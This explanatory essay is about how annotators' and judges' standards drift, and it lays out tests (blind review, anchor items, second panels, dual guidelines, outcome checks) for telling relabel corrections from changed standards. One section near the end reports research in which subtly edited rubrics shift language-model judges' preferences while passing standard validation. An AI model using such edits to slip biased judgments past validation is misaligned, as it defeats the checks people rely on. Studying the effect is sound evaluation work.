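They also review three studies in which people without feedback judged whether two photographs showed the same person. In one, people widened the category of matches or mismatches when it became rare. Another found a small widening, and the third found no significant change. The widening seems most reliable when the category has no clear boundary, as with colors. If so, rarity is more likely to affect a panel's answers about the scooter rider than about the woman behind the van, once the panel can see her properly.

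*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for spotting road hazards. People became stricter only with feedback, and without it they didn't reliably widen the category. In a study of skin lesions, the widening was weak.

Results for judgments of body size are also mixed. Albrecht and Spektor report that the effect appeared when people judged women's bodies but not men's. In the study of women's bodies, which had 419 participants, young women who saw more and more thin bodies became more likely to call in-between ones overweight. Clearer Thinking, which reruns published psychology experiments, repeated that study in 2024 with 201 participants. It found a difference in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.26).

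This is only weak evidence against the effect, because the experiment rarely showed the five mid-range images for which judgments turned out to be most sensitive. In the last 450 trials, only 6% of images came from the heavier half, which contained these five and 25 others. If the software drew evenly from that half, each participant saw one of the five only about four or five times. The original experiment had the same flaw but twice as many participants.

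A retrained detector may shift in the opposite direction from its judges. Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on items from two categories, one of which became rare halfway through. When they tested it on a similarly unbalanced set, it found only 61% of the rare items, though 99% of the items it placed in that category belonged there. It had become stricter, as models that minimize errors tend to do. If pedestrians became rare on the city's streets, the detector might narrow its concept of a pedestrian while an unaided panel widened theirs. Their disagreements would then look like the detector's mistakes, even if both standards had shifted.

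### Criteria that change during grading

In the dot experiments, people had no new reason to change their standard. Graders can also change their criteria because an item raises a question they hadn't considered. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) call this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They observed it while testing software that helps developers write automatic checks for language model output.

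Nine experienced developers each spent up to 40 minutes using software that looked for checks matching their grades of a language model's outputs. In the standard task, the model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. The developers marked outputs good or bad. They needed criteria to do this, but often had to grade some outputs before they could work out what their criteria were.

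Five of the nine developers wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of failure they hadn't anticipated. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two began by rejecting any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

These changes differ in kind. Relaxing "all" to "most" changes the standard, since an output with one common noun clearly failed the old rule. Another developer had ruled out hashtags, then saw outputs that turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and wondered whether those should count. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the developer said. The original rule arguably left that case open, so deciding it would be a refinement.

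The study is small, and it didn't measure how often developers would later grade the same output differently. Most of the developers worked on the same task, and they had little time to revise their criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the developers were adapting them to the outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers who revise a grading scheme after seeing their students' common mistakes. But teachers often arrive at a scheme they can use for the rest of the class, and developers might have done the same in a longer study.

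If graders adapt to the outputs they see, a retrained detector could influence the people who check it. Panel members who see it repeatedly label cyclists as pedestrians may start to wonder whether excluding cyclists was too strict. Unlike the students judging dots, they might be able to say what changed their minds, but a log of only their verdicts wouldn't record their reasons.

Stable labels can also hide a change in a judge's standard. One developer twice marked an output as bad just to be consistent with earlier grades, despite no longer believing that it was bad.

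## Tests that separate a correction from a changed standard

If the city suspects that its panel now understands "pedestrian" differently, it can design the review so that a change of standard would show up in the results. Five tests are useful because they address different reasons why a panel might approve a new label.

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hide which detector gave which label | The panel deferred to the new detector | The panel's own standard has moved |
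| Mix in anchor items, which have labels on record from an earlier time | The panel judges items like these differently from the first annotators | The standard has moved for other kinds of item |
| Ask a second, independent panel | The verdict depended on who was on the first panel | Both panels share a new standard |
| Judge by the original and the current guidelines separately | The new label is right only by the current guidelines | The panel misreads the original guidelines |
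| Check labels against later outcomes | The new label has nothing to do with what it should predict | It predicts well because it describes something else |

### Hiding the detectors' labels

A panel member who can see the new detector's "yes" may go along with it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how strong this influence can be. In their main experiment, online workers read 200 quotes from conversations about COVID-19 in New York and tagged them with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Five workers tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three chose it.

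Without suggestions, the workers chose 40% of the tags that the language model GPT-4 had chosen for the same quotes. Other workers, who could see GPT-4's tags, chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented the tags. Workers adopted most of the suggestions even when the screen said they came from an AI.

The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show. The tag "basing decisions on data" applied to 4 quotes when workers had no suggestions and to 19 when they did. GPT-4's F1 score against the workers' labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its tags had not changed.

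Workers who saw suggestions also felt more confident, and they failed basic comprehension questions no more often than the others. A project that relied on confidence ratings or attention checks would therefore have missed the influence. Schroeder and colleagues note that the themes were deliberately ambiguous and the workers weren't specialists, so experts might defer less to the suggestions.

The city can avoid this problem by showing its panel the images without labels. It should also include images whose labels didn't change, since panel members who know that every image is disputed may look for reasons to overturn something. The share of images with pedestrians should be about the same as in the batches the first annotators saw, because people's standards can shift when a category becomes rare.

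### Anchor items

School testing programs also need graders to keep to one standard for years. In the United States, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) gives its current scorers some answers from an earlier test along with the new ones. Comparing the old answers' original scores with the scores they get now shows how consistent scoring has been across years. To check consistency within a year, a second scorer rescores 5% of the current answers in large state samples and 25% in smaller national ones.

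The two figures are most informative together. If scorers agree with one another on 90% of answers and with their predecessors on 90%, there is no sign of drift. If they agree with their predecessors on only 80%, something has changed beyond ordinary inconsistency. The tests can be years apart. For example, NAEP's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* lists how often scorers in 2020 gave nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 the same score as before.

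Such comparisons test the scorers only if the scoring rules are the same. The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center (2024), which runs an international test of mathematics and science, therefore requires scoring guides for reused questions to stay unchanged. If the guide and the scorers both changed, a shift in scores could come from either.

The city's anchors should include cyclists whom the first annotators labeled "no". If the panel labels 30 of 40 such cyclists as pedestrians, the standard has changed, even if the panel labels people walking correctly. Anchors that show only obvious walkers and empty streets would not reveal this change.

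How a project picks its anchors can also create the appearance of drift. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (Donoghue, McClellan and Hess, 2022) studied designs in which current raters rescore old papers. Suppose 20% of the city's stored images show pedestrians, and both the first annotators and today's panel mislabel 5% of the images with pedestrians and 5% of those without. The first annotators would have labeled 23% of the images "yes". The city now picks 100 images originally labeled "yes" and 100 originally labeled "no".

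Today's panel would answer "yes" to only about 86 of these 200, so it would seem stricter than the first annotators even though it applies the same standard. About 17 of the 100 old "yes" labels were mistakes, and the panel reverses most of them. Only about one of the old "no" labels was a missed pedestrian, so the panel has few "no" labels to correct.

Weighting the anchors by how common each old label is (23% yes and 77% no) brings the panel's share of "yes" answers back to 23%. The calculations in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* support this kind of reweighting for the rate of exact agreement and the comparison of average scores. Even after reweighting, the usual significance tests may not be valid.

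### A second panel

Adjudicators sometimes agree barely more often than chance would predict, so the city should have a second panel judge the same images without seeing the first panel's verdicts.

Two panels from the same pool could share a new standard, so the second panel is a better test if its members trained on the original instructions and have never worked with the new detector.

### Judging by two sets of guidelines

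The most direct test is to have the panel judge the labels under each set of instructions separately. Suppose the city has now written new instructions that count cyclists and scooter riders as pedestrians. Half the panel judges every changed label by the original instructions and, some weeks later, by the new ones. The other half uses the reverse order, so that any effect of the first round on the second doesn't always go in the same direction.

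Of 10,000 stored images, retraining changed the labels of 200. The panel reaches these verdicts:

| By the original guidelines | By the current guidelines | Changed labels | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New label approved | New label approved | 120 | Corrections |
| New label rejected | New label approved | 50 | A changed standard |
| New label rejected | New label rejected | 30 | New mistakes |

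If the city had asked only about current usage, the panel would have approved 170 of the 200 labels (85%), and the city might have announced 170 corrections, though at most 120 of those appear to be corrections.

Even those 120 labels may include some refinements. If the original instructions don't settle a case and the panel must answer yes or no, its members will probably answer as they would today. The man on the electric scooter could then end up among the corrections, or among the 50 if the members read "on foot" strictly. Letting the panel answer "the instructions don't settle this" would separate out many of these cases.

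The 30 labels that the panel rejected under both sets of guidelines are probably the detector's errors, such as labeling a reflection in a shop window as a person. Some may be the panel's errors, for instance if its members overlooked a person who is hard to see.

### When the panel reverses itself

Panels don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the city repeats the exercise, and each verdict has a 10% chance of changing, independently for the two sets of guidelines. The chance that an image keeps both verdicts is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The chance that only its verdict under the original guidelines changes is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that only its verdict under the current guidelines changes is also 0.09. The chance that both change is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

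The expected number of labels that the panel approves under both guidelines in the second round is therefore

$$0.81\times120+0.09\times50+0.01\times30=102$$

The same calculation gives the other groups.

| New label approved | First round | Expected in the second round |
|---|---|---|
| Under both guidelines | 120 | 102 |
| Only under the current guidelines | 50 | 54 |
| Only under the original guidelines | 0 | 14 |
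| Under neither | 30 | 30 |

The group that suggests a changed standard is about the same size in both rounds, but about 10 of its original 50 labels leave and about 14 others join. In total, 38 of the 200 labels change groups. The city could reasonably say that about a quarter of its relabels seem to reflect a changed standard, but after one round it shouldn't be very confident about any particular image.

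If the panel's mistakes were independent, some labels should have fallen into the "only under the original guidelines" group in the first round too. Two verdicts differ when exactly one of them is wrong, so we would expect a 10% reversal rate if about 5% of verdicts were wrong. At that error rate, about 6 of the 120 corrections would have landed in this group by accident. None did, which suggests that the panel tends to make the same mistake under both sets of guidelines, for example by overlooking the same half-hidden woman twice. Such repeated mistakes can make a correction look like a new mistake, but not like a changed standard.

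Taking the majority of three independent verdicts would reduce the error rate from about 5% to under 1%.

### Errors that both detectors share

So far the panel has reviewed only the 200 images on which the detectors disagree. The detectors agree on the other 9,800, but some of those labels may also be wrong. If 3% are wrong by the original guidelines, reviewing only the disputed images misses 294 errors that both detectors make.

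| Errors by the original guidelines | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Among the 200 disputed images | 120 | 80 |
| Among the other 9,800 | 294 | 294 |
| All errors | 414 (4.1%) | 374 (3.7%) |
| Error rate the city would calculate from the disputed images alone | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The shared errors add equally to both totals, so the review correctly shows that the new detector makes 40 fewer errors. But the city would think the new detector had eliminated a third of the errors, when it had eliminated only about a tenth. The new detector would also make almost five times as many errors as the city thought.

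Medical researchers call rechecking only the disputed cases "discrepant resolution", and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against using it to measure a test's accuracy. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an example in which a new test and an existing one disagree about 9 of 220 patients. A reference standard agrees with the new test in 8 of these cases and with the existing test in 1.

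Suppose the researchers correct the existing test's wrong results only in those 9 cases. The tests then appear to agree on 99.5% of patients instead of 95.9%, and the new test appears to have found 45 of 46 people with the disease. But both tests were wrong about 7 of the patients on whom they agreed, and the new test found only 44 of the 51 people who had the disease. The FDA points out that settling the disputes by tossing a coin would also have raised the apparent agreement, because changing only the disputed results can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse.

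Checking a random sample of the agreed cases too would fix this. If the city reviewed 500 of its 9,800 undisputed images and found 15 errors, it could estimate an error rate of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.8% to 4.9%, or about 180 to 480 wrong labels. The estimate is rough, but the city would know that these errors outnumber the ones it found in the old detector's disputed labels.

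### Disputed benchmark labels and 20 controls

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) reviewed some undisputed items along with the disputed ones. They were comparing two AI judges of other models' answers: JEV, an inexpensive system that returns a verdict and probabilities without an explanation, and OpenAI's GPT-6. Each judge's score depends on how often it matches existing benchmark labels, so errors in those labels could distort the comparison.

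The team took 990 items from three benchmarks. RewardBench labels which of two responses is better, JudgeBench does the same for difficult questions in subjects such as mathematics and coding, and HaluEval labels whether an answer is faithful to a supplied text. On 163 items, at least one of the two judges contradicted the benchmark's label. A team member judged all 163, and 20 controls on which both judges had matched the label. This reviewer didn't see the labels or the judges' verdicts, and didn't know which items were controls.

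The two judges, GPT-6 and JEV, contradicted each other on 108 items. On JudgeBench, the reviewed labels matched GPT-6 in 57 of 69 cases and JEV in one, with 11 undecided. GPT-6 also did better on RewardBench (17 to 5, with 7 undecided) and HaluEval (8 to 2).

On the other 55 items, both judges contradicted the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Both judges contradict the label | Review upholds the label | Review supports the judges | Undecided | Controls upheld |
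|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 14 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 of 7 |
| JudgeBench | 15 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 of 7 |
| HaluEval | 26 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 6 of 6 |

According to the review, almost all of the disputed HaluEval labels were wrong. In 23 of the 24 cases, the benchmark labeled an answer hallucinated although the supplied text supported it. Replacing the labels raised JEV's accuracy on the HaluEval items from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead.

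These HaluEval relabels are good candidates for corrections, because anyone can still check whether the supplied text supports the answer. But the reviewer followed the instructions that Li and colleagues had written for the AI judges, and nobody judged the items separately by the benchmarks' original guidelines. On RewardBench, where labels record which response is better, an overturned label could easily reflect a different standard for a good response.

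The review upheld 18 of the 20 controls and left 2 undecided. This is some evidence that the reviewer wasn't overturning labels indiscriminately, but only weak evidence that the undisputed labels are right, because 20 controls are few compared with the 827 undisputed labels in the 990-item set. If 3% of those labels were wrong, there would be about 25 errors, and a random sample of 20 would still have a 54% chance of containing none. Even at a 14% error rate, the sample would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors.

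The plan called for a second human reviewer, but a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, took that role instead. It agreed fairly well with the human reviewer on JudgeBench and HaluEval (kappa 0.74 and 0.81) but poorly on RewardBench (0.29). One of the paper's authors, who had already seen the overall results, decided the 39 items on which the human and the model disagreed.

Li and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and also that the audit wasn't random and was done by members of their own team. A different reviewer probably wouldn't overturn a result of 57 to 1, but might well change one of 17 to 5 on a question of preference.

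### Checking labels against later outcomes

Some labels imply a prediction, and a project can wait to see whether it comes true. *Major shifts in the treatment and prognosis of prostate cancer* (Berney, Fisher and colleagues, 2007) draws on follow-up records for 1,789 men in the UK diagnosed with prostate cancer between 1991 and 1996. The men had received only hormonal therapy or watchful waiting, in which doctors monitor the disease and hold off on treatment. A panel of specialist pathologists reviewed the original diagnoses and Gleason scores using internationally agreed criteria.

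The panel reassigned 133 of the men, about 7%, to a nonmalignant diagnosis. Among the men with cancer, it raised Gleason scores across a wide range. The revised scores predicted prognosis more accurately than the originals.

When researchers reread the Connecticut slides, survival at each score seemed to improve just because men had moved between scores. Comparing how well two sets of scores predict the outcomes of the same men avoids that illusion. The revised scores predicted outcomes better, but they should have predicted worse if the panel had raised scores at random. This is good evidence that the panel was responding to something real in the tissue.

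This is more direct evidence that the new scores are useful than that they still measure the old concept, because a label can predict better by describing a different concept. Suppose the city's cameras record 1,000 people at a junction over a year, of whom 700 are walking, 200 are cycling and 100 are sitting in cars. Collisions injure 14 of the walkers and 6 of the cyclists.

| | Injured among those labeled "pedestrian" | Injured among the rest |
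|---|---|---|
| Cyclists excluded | 14 of 700 (2%) | 6 of 300 (2%) |
| Cyclists included | 20 of 900 (2.2%) | 0 of 100 (0%) |

The old label doesn't help predict injuries, because the injury rate is the same whether or not the label applies. The new label predicts them better because it separates people who are exposed to traffic from people who aren't. But the old label was still correct for every cyclist under the original instructions, which didn't count cyclists as pedestrians.

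Gleason scores have changed in a similar way. According to *ISUP Grade Group Migration Between Prostate Biopsy and Radical Prostatectomy*, the 2005 conference told pathologists to report the highest growth pattern in place of the second most common. A sample that is mostly pattern 3, with some 4 and a little 5, would go from 3 + 4 = 7 to 3 + 5 = 8. If a small amount of pattern 5 makes a cancer more dangerous, the 8 will predict the outcome better, even though the 7 was correct under the earlier rule.

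If the score's purpose defines the concept, better prediction would be evidence that the revision was a correction. A doctor in 1991 who wanted to know how aggressive a tumor was might have accepted the revised score as the right answer. But if the concept is defined by the written rule for combining patterns, the doctor's original score can be right even if it predicts poorly.

The 133 men the panel judged cancer-free are a stronger case for correction, because the question in 1991 was already whether the tissue contained cancer. If the panel was right, hardly any of these men should have died of prostate cancer, apart from those whose tumor the biopsy needle missed. A high death rate from prostate cancer among them would count against the panel, whatever criteria it had used.

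An outcome check requires that the people who relabel the items don't know the outcomes, since otherwise they could raise the scores of patients who died. It also requires a later outcome to compare the labels against, which some concepts don't have. For example, no later event will show whether a product review was sarcastic in the sense the first annotators had in mind.

### Edits that pass validation

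A project that compares labels under two sets of guidelines should word both carefully. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports experiments in which language models judged other models' answers against a written rubric. Small edits to the rubric changed which answers a judge favored in a particular domain, even though the edits seemed natural and kept the same criteria. The paper calls this Rubric-Induced Preference Drift.

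The edited rubrics passed standard validation because performance on the benchmarks used to check them stayed the same. Yet accuracy in the affected domain fell by up to 27.9%. Other models trained on the judges' verdicts also picked up the bias.

An average can easily hide this kind of change. Suppose 3% of the city's anchor images were taken at night, and a rewording of the guidelines reduces the panel's accuracy on them from 90% to 65%. Accuracy on the whole anchor set would fall by only 0.75 percentage points, which the city would probably attribute to chance. To detect the change, the city would need to include more night images and report accuracy on them separately.

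The experiments used language models, and people may be less sensitive to small changes in wording. Still, the city has reason to give its panel the original instructions word for word. An edited version might change the standard that the test is supposed to recover, and the panel's verdicts would still look like evidence about the original standard.

### People who can no longer apply the old standard

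A panel can do well on all these tests and still be unable to judge as the first annotators did. The students who judged blue dots shifted their standard even when promised money for staying consistent. A pathologist who scored slides in 1990 has since seen thousands more, and one who trained later never used the 1990 thresholds, which nobody fully wrote down.

NAEP tries to prevent this loss. Its scorers must qualify by scoring answers from previous years, and after each test the staff update their notes on how they dealt with particular problems. If a new type of answer appears, they record how they applied the scoring guide to it, so that later trainers can teach the same decision.

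The city could borrow both practices. Before judging anything by the original instructions, panel members would have to reproduce the first annotators' labels on a set of old images, except any that were plainly mistakes. But success would show only that they can apply the standard to the kinds of image in that set, since many rules would fit the same labels. The city also can't now write the notes that its engineers didn't make at the time.

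Any careful reader can still apply the exclusion of cyclists because it is written down. But the original instructions don't say how much of a person must be visible. The first annotators may have shared a habit, such as answering "no" when they could see less than a third of the body. If nobody recorded that habit and no old labels of such images survive, today's panel will apply its own habit and sincerely report that it followed the original instructions. Some of the 120 apparent corrections would then reflect a changed standard, and a second panel with the same habit as today's would approve them too.
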